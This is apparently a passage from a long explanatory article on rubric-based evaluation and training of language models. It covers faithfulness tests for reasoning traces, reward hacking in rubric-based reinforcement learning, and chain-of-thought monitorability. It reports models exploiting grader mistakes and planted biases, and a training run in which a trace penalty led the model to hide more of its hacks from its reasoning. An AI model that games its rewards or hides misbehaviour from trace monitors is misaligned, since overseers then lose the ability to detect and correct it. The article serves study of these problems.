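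### Checking the tests themselves

To check whether a faithfulness test works, researchers need traces or explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. One way to get them is to teach a model a fact that its answer will depend on, as Zaman and Srivastava did in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025). For example, they might teach one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should then answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A working test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and guessing would do so half the time.

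None of the seven tests beat guessing for both models on all four tasks. Rewording the trace was the most reliable test, clearly beating guessing in five of the eight combinations of model and task. But the models were small, they didn't always adopt the new facts, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. A prediction test scored close to zero, largely because it often gave both explanations the same score and ties counted as failures. It also asked the predictor for the answer to the original question instead of an altered one, so the result is weak evidence about NSG.

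A May 2026 meta-evaluation by Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked faithfulness tests against constructed cases with a known ground truth. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that tests that tamper with the trace did worse than chance. It used human judgements from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of over 1,000 traces that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful. One test deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. Given one faithful and one unfaithful trace, it scored the faithful one higher only 35% of the time. On the same measure, treating every wrong answer as unfaithful reached 70%, and asking GPT-4o mini to judge the trace reached 77%.

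Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which really solved a problem can work out the answer again after a step is deleted. A rationalisation built around the answer may be more fragile. The deletion test would then wrongly mark the competent model as unfaithful, much as the corruption tests can penalise a model that repairs errors.

There are also reasons to be cautious about GPT-4o mini's result. The annotators couldn't see the underlying process, so they could only label traces by how faithful they looked, and a model may agree with them for equally superficial reasons. GPT-4o mini was also less accurate on traces that led to wrong answers (68%) than on those that led to right ones (83%), and most of the traces labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers.

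On this evidence, no test can reliably confirm that the reasoning in an individual trace produced the answer. A failed cue test is easier to trust than a low step-deletion score, because the experimenter chose the influence and saw the answer change.

### Changing the evidence instead of reading the trace

An evaluator can also ignore the explanation and check whether the answer depends on the right evidence. This works even when a product hides its reasoning trace. Kim and Kim recommend using both changes that should affect the answer and changes that shouldn't, such as a different name or layout. They also recommend looking for the same pattern across several cases, because a model's answers vary by chance.

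For the chest-pain case, a developer might run each version 20 times. These results are invented.

| Version of the case | Runs that rank dissection first |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Patient is 59 instead of 58 | 19 |
| Equal blood pressure in both arms | 18 |
| "Severe" pain instead of "tearing" | 5 |
| "Severe" pain and equal blood pressure | 4 |

The model's diagnosis depends heavily on the word "tearing" and hardly at all on the blood pressures. The last two rows leave out "tearing" to check whether that word was settling the diagnosis before the blood pressures could affect it. The model still hardly uses them. A hospital should therefore expect the model to miss most dissections in patients with ordinary-sounding pain and unequal blood pressures, even though its reply to the original case cites the blood pressures as evidence.

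An expert has to decide in advance how the answer should change. Many people with a dissection have equal blood pressure in both arms, so a good model might still rank dissection first in the third version but express less confidence. The altered patient also has to be medically plausible. Mayne and colleagues found that an automatic editing method could produce patients with inconsistent details, so they paired similar real records instead.

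In scientific work, evaluators can give the model evidence that contradicts what it already knows. An agent that reports an inverse-square law from data on orbits may have worked it out from the data or just recognised gravity. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, built simulated worlds with slightly different laws, such as a force that weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Code received a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to report the law. Chauhan checked whether the reported law was right and, separately, whether it predicted new data.

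In 20 trials with altered laws, 8 reports predicted well and 5 identified the law, but only 2 did both. All five reports on drag, the force that slows a moving object, predicted well, though only one identified the right law. In one of the others, the agent's analysis supported an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent chose the familiar linear law because it was simpler. Four of the five gravity reports identified the altered law, but only one predicted well, perhaps because small errors add up over several orbits.

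The study was unfinished, with only 22 of 60 planned trials graded. Two of those used the familiar laws, so the results can't show that the agent's prior knowledge caused its failures. The drag trials do show how a test with new data can miss a wrong law. The linear law passed because its predictions were too close to the true ones on the data Chauhan used.

### What each test can establish and what it costs

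| Test | What it can establish | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Add a cue | A known influence changed the answer, and the trace didn't disclose it | Needs many questions, because only switched answers count; covers only planted influences |
| Cut or corrupt the trace | The answer depends on the written steps | Needs the full trace and a way to make the model continue from altered text; can penalise a model that repairs errors |
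| Predict altered cases | Explanations help someone forecast the model's behaviour | Needs many paired cases and several predictors; an average can hide badly misleading explanations |
| Change the evidence | The answer responds to the evidence that should matter | Needs experts to write the variants and the expected changes, and repeated runs; covers only the factors they vary |

To test a claim about expert reasoning, it is usually best to start by changing the evidence, because this shows whether the answer depends on what an expert would use. If people will also rely on the trace to catch hidden influences, the developer should add a cue test that uses the kinds of cues the model will encounter in use, including ones that arrive through tools. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness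 results, so buyers may have to run these tests themselves. The results apply only to the version tested, so a developer should repeat the tests after further training, especially if that training penalises what the model writes in its trace.

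## Training models on rubric scores of their outputs

Developers use rubric scores to train models as well as to test them. Training on these scores can lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits the grader's mistakes or gaps in the rubric.

### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and about 20,000 in science. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the prompt's rubric. An algorithm then adjusted the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The adjusted model wrote the next batch of answers, and the cycle repeated.

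The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer only with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and a positive $A_i$ makes similar answers more likely. If four answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, their values of $A$ are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these values unchanged, so a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on training, and neither does a grader that scores every answer too high by the same amount. Grading errors do harm when they favour some answers over others, because training then makes the favoured kind more common.

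The reward can be the weighted sum from the first section or a single rating from 1 to 10 that the grader gives after reading the whole rubric. The single rating worked better in this study. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

Much of the benefit may come from having a reference answer. In a separate experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, training on plain ratings gave a score of 23.9%. Letting the grader compare each answer with a reference raised the score to 31.7%, and using rubrics that a model wrote from the references raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so a model with a good reference answer may write training rubrics about as useful as an expert's.

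GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain may only show that the model learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because its questions have an answer key.

### A grader that gives undeserved credit

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test, by a Scale AI team that included Gunjal, of what happens when a better grader checks the results. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. They compared both graders' verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in the training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with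 the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training grader had just started giving credit. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

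Suppose a grader using the warfarin rubric from an earlier section has already credited a reply for recommending paracetamol. At the next check, it also gives credit for listing signs of bleeding (4 points), mentioning the warfarin clinic (3) and suggesting heat and gentle movement (2). On bleeding, the reply says only to "watch for warning signs", so all three panel members reject that credit. The exploitation rate is 4/9, or 44%. The paracetamol criterion doesn't count because its credit isn't new. If any panel member had accepted the vague warning, the rate would have been zero.

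| Field | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The 65% is the undeserved share of new credit, not of the model's total score. It could also rise because the model has fewer real improvements left to make. But the medical model trained with the weak grader did get worse after step 200 on HealthBench, scored by GPT-4.1. It improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, still above where it started. With the strong grader, the model reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

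The team repeated the medical test with the weak grader on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem also occurs in larger models. They didn't repeat the strong-grader test at those sizes.

Across 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, the graders kept making three kinds of mistake. The examples here are invented.

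| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires signs of bleeding and advice on when to seek help, but the reply gives only the signs |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires an explanation of why ibuprofen is risky, but the reply only advises against it |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion requires a check with the warfarin clinic, but the reply only mentions "regular monitoring" |

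The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. All three matter for reasoning criteria. For example, a grader that fills in a missing explanation gives credit for reasoning that isn't in the answer.

Some of the strong grader's apparent mistakes may be the panel's. On a separate set of answers marked by medical experts, the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, had a macro-F1 of 80.2, and the panel's unanimous verdicts had 80.5. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, had 76.3, so the panel is a better reference for judging the weak grader than for judging the strong one.

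### Better scores from worse answers

A grader can also apply the rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with the original model's answers on 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without them. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them.

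The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims overall. As a model met more of a prompt's presence criteria during training, the number of false claims tended to rise, while the share of claims that were false hardly changed.

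The comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral about length, because the panel had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training had produced. A panel without this instruction might have preferred the original less often.

The researchers think the rubrics' content explains much of the harm. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

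The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics, and some of its criteria are odd. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric from it for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One criterion requires two names for the injury to appear at least twice each, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Neither would help someone who wanted only the age range.

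The same comparison gave a milder result on HealthBench prompts. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on about 68% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, and the original model on about 57% when judging without them. Absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, which may help explain why the panel favoured the trained model less strongly when using its rubrics. That weighting doesn't explain why the trained model's answers were less bad, because the model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases.

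The evidence is also limited because the researchers ran each training setup once, on models much smaller than the leading ones, and used models for all the judging. They didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria, so they can't show that the shortage of absence criteria caused the decline.

### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gets closer to identifying a cause by keeping the same criteria and changing how the reward combines them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub and measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

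| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The model trained on the weighted sum answered a question about a baby with a fever in more than 10,000 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in unnecessary text.

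The researchers blame compensation, which lets a model make up for missing the crucial advice by earning easier points elsewhere. They showed this before any training by editing 300 answers and rescoring them. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the average reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. The test takes few resources, and a developer could run it on any rubric before training on it.

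Giving credit only for complete groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using the overall rating recovered slightly more. Both methods still left the model far below where it started, so the weighted sum is only part of the problem. Length doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate.

Training the same model to copy example answers from RubricHub worked much better on this measure, raising its appropriateness to 66.3. It also led to a higher HealthBench score than training on the weighted sum. But the model lost about five points on each of two multiple-choice tests, one in medicine and one in science.

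The effect also varied by field. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. When two models compared the writing without a rubric, both chose the trained version almost every time.

In science, though, the two judges disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in nearly every pair, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained one in 90% of them. A comparison without a rubric can therefore depend heavily on which model is judging. The medical finding is better supported because both judges preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

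### CHERRL and planted biases

In ordinary training, nobody knows the grader's biases in advance, which makes it hard to tell when a model starts to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers built a test environment called CHERRL to get around this. They added a known bias to the grader's score:

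$$\text{reward} = \text{ordinary rubric score} + 0.5 \times b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, phrases that wish the user well, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format. Since the researchers recorded both parts of the reward, they could see when the total kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell.

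They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on medical conversations and on a set of instruction-following tasks. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table compares the step when the exploitation began with how closely the feature was linked to good answers in the first 60 steps. An odds ratio below 1 means good answers contained the feature less often than bad ones.

| Feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
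|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Good wishes | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

The model generally found a feature sooner when good answers already tended to contain it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that training on the real task makes such features more common before the model starts to exploit them. If this is right, a model will first find biases toward the features that look most like good work, such as technical vocabulary in a medical answer.

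The damage depended on which feature earned the bonus. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and to 43.2 with one for good wishes. With a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus. Its best version dated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average, although it was 82 steps late on the format run. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent seems to do better because it compares early answers with late ones, which makes a habit such as self-praise easier to notice. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure false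 alarms. A planted bonus worth half a point is also probably easier to spot than the mixture of small biases in a real grader.

### Better graders and earlier stopping

Using a stronger grader is the remedy with the clearest evidence. In the Scale AI study, it kept the exploitation rate from rising and reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the answers still got worse on average. Cost is also a considerable drawback, as Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger grader in *Rubric Dropout*, costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

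A developer who can't afford a strong grader throughout training can use one at intervals and stop training when its scores start to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside grader. The model writes answers with access to the rubric, and the developer measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. This gap usually shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But because the signal is based on the rubric, it can't reveal that the rubric is poor.

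Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step. The grader scores all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies just one criterion earns nothing on the steps that leave that criterion out. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tracked the models' quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model with about half the criteria left out.

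| | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, ordinary training | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Best score, dropout | 31.5 | 69.8 |
| Average late in training, ordinary | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Average late in training, dropout | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout improved the late averages by 2.0 and 7.0 points but didn't stop the decline. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a score of 67.5, ten points more than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. Nearly all settings had only one run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

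Repeated criteria weaken the method because, if two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups improved the late averages by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

### Repairing the rubric

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that is meant to find a rubric's gaps before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the fault is serious. A third revises the rubric so that the bad answer no longer gets full marks, and a reviewer checks that the useful criteria remain. The cycle runs up to seven times. For example, a rubric about the capital of France might give full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The revised rubric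 would also check the continent.

On average across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer.

The researchers then trained three small models on rubrics from different methods, and RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. It led on every measure that corrects for length or style, which suggests the gains didn't come just from longer answers. The researchers call this indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking. They used general chat prompts and didn't test whether quality falls during long training runs, as it did in the medical studies.

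Model-written rubrics leave room for such attacks. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests them on tasks with no valid answer, where the honest response is to admit that the evidence is insufficient. On 45 cases chosen to be difficult, misleading answers exploited even the best generator's rubrics 36% of the time. They never exploited rubrics that followed a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims. But the measured rate depends heavily on how the test checks for exploitation. For one generator, three versions of the check gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76% on the same rubrics, answers and scores.

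There is little direct evidence yet that adding absence criteria fixes a rubric that consists almost entirely of presence criteria, though it seems an obvious remedy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rewrote each group of criteria and added a clause that cancels the group's credit if the answer contains a serious fault. Recommending a needless high-risk test lowered an answer's score by 5.8 points under the new reward and by nothing under the original. However, after training, the version with these clauses scored 36.8 for appropriateness and the version without them 34.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

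Absence criteria are also harder to write and grade. A rubric can list the five facts an answer should contain, but not every false statement it might include. A general criterion such as "contains no medical errors" covers them all, but applying it reliably requires a grader with enough medical knowledge to recognise the errors.

When a program can check the final answer, a developer can withhold rubric credit from wrong answers. *LongTraceRL* (2026) tested this rule on questions about long documents. The average score was 59.0 with the rule and 57.1 without it. Without the rule, wrong answers could earn points by listing names that looked relevant.

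### What a score is worth after training

Once a developer has trained a model on a rubric, a high score on that rubric is weak evidence that the answers are good. Late in ordinary training, the 8-billion-parameter model in the *Rubric Dropout* study averaged 94.8% of the available reward on its science rubrics, but its ResearchQA score under the stronger grader was about 17 points below its peak.

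New prompts and a better grader can reveal that the model has been exploiting the old grader's mistakes. In the Scale AI study, HealthBench scores fell for the model trained with the weak grader, even though its training reward never showed the decline. But new prompts and a better grader may not reveal what a rubric leaves out, because a new rubric may have the same gaps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, coverage, scored on new conversations with physician-written rubrics, rose while the answers became less appropriate, so reporting coverage alone would have suggested an improvement.

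These studies show that the problem in the earlier Bayesian example, where training raised the pass rate without improving the process, also occurs in practice. They measured the quality of the answers rather than the process behind them, but the same concern applies to reasoning criteria because a criterion that requires an explanation is also a presence criterion.

The evidence of harm comes mostly from small Qwen models, and all three studies that found a decline in medical answers during ordinary training used RubricHub's model-written rubrics. Larger models trained on carefully written rubrics may do much better. To find out, a developer needs a test that differs from the training reward in more than its prompts. The test could use known diagnoses, criteria aimed at likely faults, or experts who compare the answers without seeing the rubric. If the developer also uses that test to choose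 which version to release, the chosen version's score will tend to be slightly too high, so the developer needs fresh cases for the final check.

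## Training models on the reasoning itself

Even with a perfect grader, rewarding only the final answer gives full credit to unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer, and training then makes such reasoning more common. Developers can address this by rewarding the reasoning too, but whether they should depends largely on whether they grade the argument the user reads or the model's private reasoning trace.

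### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model made four attempts at each of 170 problems, including those from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four PhD students with substantial training in mathematics then checked the solutions by hand and could add to the list.

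They identified six kinds of flaw. For example, a solution might test a rule on three numbers and declare it true for all numbers, or divide by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero. Another kind, called a miracle step, is a jump to a correct result with no valid derivation. In one case, a model solves a wrong equation, gets $x = -827$, and on the next line writes the correct answer, $x = 73$. The annotators counted 131 flaws, 21 of which were miracle steps.

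The researchers suspected that the model already had the answer from somewhere else, so they made it answer without showing any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the collection of problems. Picking 64 AIME answers at random would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws.

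This is good evidence that the model can often reach an answer without the written derivation but, as Mang and colleagues acknowledge, weaker evidence that it memorised the answer during its original training. The model might instead have used clues in the question to narrow down the possibilities. The gap between 83% and 63% also seems to be based on few cases.

### The Rubric Reward Model

To reward sound derivations, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each training problem. A typical rubric gives one point for stating a strategy, six for calculating and verifying the necessary properties, and three for linking them to the conclusion. The criteria must describe things a grader can observe, such as "correctly writes the distance formula", so the researchers told Gemini not to use terms like "rigor" and "clear thinking". The rubric must also accept any valid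 method.

Gemini then scored a large set of solutions against these rubrics, and the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B, called the Rubric Reward Model, to predict those scores. It reads the problem, the rubric and the whole solution, writes an analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 10. The researchers divided this score by ten and used it in place of the right-or-wrong reward in a new training run on about 9,000 problems.

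The Rubric Reward Model had an F1 of 0.69 at detecting flawed solutions that reach the right answer, compared with 0.38 for an existing process reward model and 0.55 for a small model given only the list of flaws. However, 17.6% of the solutions that the Rubric Reward Model scored ten out of ten were flawed.

### How much the training improved

The headline result is a rise in Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 62.6%. A problem counts towards this score if at least one of 1,024 attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. If $v_i$ is the probability that a single attempt at problem $i$ passes both checks, the expected score over $M$ problems with $N$ attempts each is

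$$\text{Verified Pass@}N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1 - (1 - v_i)^N\right]$$

A model that solves a problem soundly only once in 1,000 attempts has a 64% chance of getting credit for it at $N = 1024$. The measure therefore shows which problems a model can ever solve soundly, but it is a poor guide to whether a user who asks once will get a sound solution.

The annotators' verdicts come closer to that. Mang and colleagues used them to check Gemini's accuracy as a judge, but the verdicts can also be used to compare the two models.

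| | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024, judged by Gemini | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps, labelled by Gemini | 175 | 50 |
| Right answers with flawed reasoning, judged by people | 152 of 403 (38%) | 153 of 457 (33%) |

Annotators counted 304 sound solutions with rubric training and 251 without it, apparently from the same number of attempts. But the number of flawed solutions with right answers didn't fall, and their share fell by only about four percentage points.

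The drop in miracle steps was probably smaller than it looks. Mang and colleagues excluded from that count every flawed solution that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, because the rubric reward couldn't have corrected it. The count therefore omits the solutions in which a model has learned to satisfy the rubric without reasoning soundly, which is the failure a sceptic would look for.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so the model may have learned only to produce solutions that Gemini scores highly. Two results count against this. Gemini was, if anything, stricter with the rubric-trained model, accepting 1 of its 153 flawed solutions and 8 of the other model's 152. The share of AIME problems with at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts, which can be checked against an answer key, also rose from about 58% to 84% by the paper's figures.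 More varied guesses could raise that share, but better mathematics is at least as likely an explanation.

The researchers couldn't tell how much of the benefit came from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's knowledge. To find out, they would have needed Gemini to score every step without a rubric, which they couldn't afford because it would have taken about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

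### The graded text was the solution itself

The Rubric Reward Model graded everything the trained model wrote. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, and the grader received the whole response as the "student's answer". The model had no separate private trace, and neither did the models in the experiments by Uesato and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues in the first section.

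So the study supports rewarding an argument that the reader will see. It doesn't show what happens when a developer rewards the reasoning trace that a model writes before its reply, which people use to find out what the model is doing. Mang and colleagues also didn't test whether the graded text remained a good guide to the model's behaviour.

Sanders and colleagues rewarded thinking traces, using their checklists of known errors. They report that this improved accuracy on difficult tasks by 45% over training with a general model as the judge. Their results approached those of training with checkable answers, with as few as 20% of the answer labels. Ríos-García and colleagues, who studied the AI scientists, also want developers to make reasoning a training target. The accuracy gain that Sanders and colleagues report is a reason to do so, but accuracy can rise while the trace becomes less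 informative.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and the reasoning became less informative.

The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

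| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Terms about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who judged this run by its traces would have thought the model was giving up shortcuts, when it was probably taking more.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because the quoted passage gives no matching figure for hacks in the comparison run. The evidence is also limited to one small run, and even at the end the model's reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

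The loss is still serious for anyone who relies on traces. Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions are hacks and that honest solutions never come with talk of hacking. With 11.2% of hacks unmentioned, the chance that a solution with a clean trace is a hack is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.112}{0.10 \times 0.112 + 0.90} \approx 1.2\%$$

If the model leaves 36.4% of its hacks unmentioned, 3.9% of clean traces conceal a hack. That is three times the earlier share, even if the model hacks no more often than before.

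### Why a graded trace tells less

An invented example shows how this happens. A model writes code and earns 1 point if the code passes a set of tests. A genuine solution passes 60% of the time, while code that stores the expected outputs always passes. To discourage storing outputs, the developer can deduct 0.6 points either when the trace mentions it or when an inspection of the code finds it. These are the average rewards.

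| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning the shortcut | Penalty for shortcuts found in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes honest code | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Without a penalty, the shortcut pays, but the model gains nothing by hiding it. A developer who reads the traces can notice the problem and write better tests. A penalty on the trace makes silence worth 0.6 points, and the shortcut still beats honest work. Inspecting the code removes the advantage of the shortcut whether or not the model mentions it. (The last column assumes that the inspection always works. If it caught fewer than two-thirds of the shortcuts, they would still earn more than honest code.)

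Rewarding good reasoning in a trace causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer gives credit when the trace for the chest-pain case mentions a heart attack as an alternative. The model may learn to weigh the two diagnoses, or it may learn to write "a heart attack is also possible" before giving the answer it would have given anyway. Both earn the credit, so the sentence becomes much weaker evidence that the model considered the alternative.

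This gives developers a positive reason to use output-only rewards, beyond the earlier arguments that results are what matter and that process checks are expensive. Even a developer who cares a great deal about the process has a reason to leave the trace out of the reward, because an ungraded trace can still show what the model is learning from the rewards. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

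*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, makes the broader safety argument that people can read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. This monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and the ability to do it may be fragile. The paper recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect that ability.

### Is an ungraded trace worth protecting?

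A reasoning trace may become less useful even if it isn't graded. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. More capable base models and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

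The UK AI Security Institute has reached a similar view from testing models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make a model easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Google's comparison run suggests that traces still have some value as a safeguard, since the model kept mentioning hacking when nothing penalised it for doing so. If traces were already nearly useless, it would be reasonable to train on them for the gain in accuracy. But they are already losing value for several reasons, and developers should not weaken them further without another safeguard to replace them.

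### Rewarding the argument but not the trace

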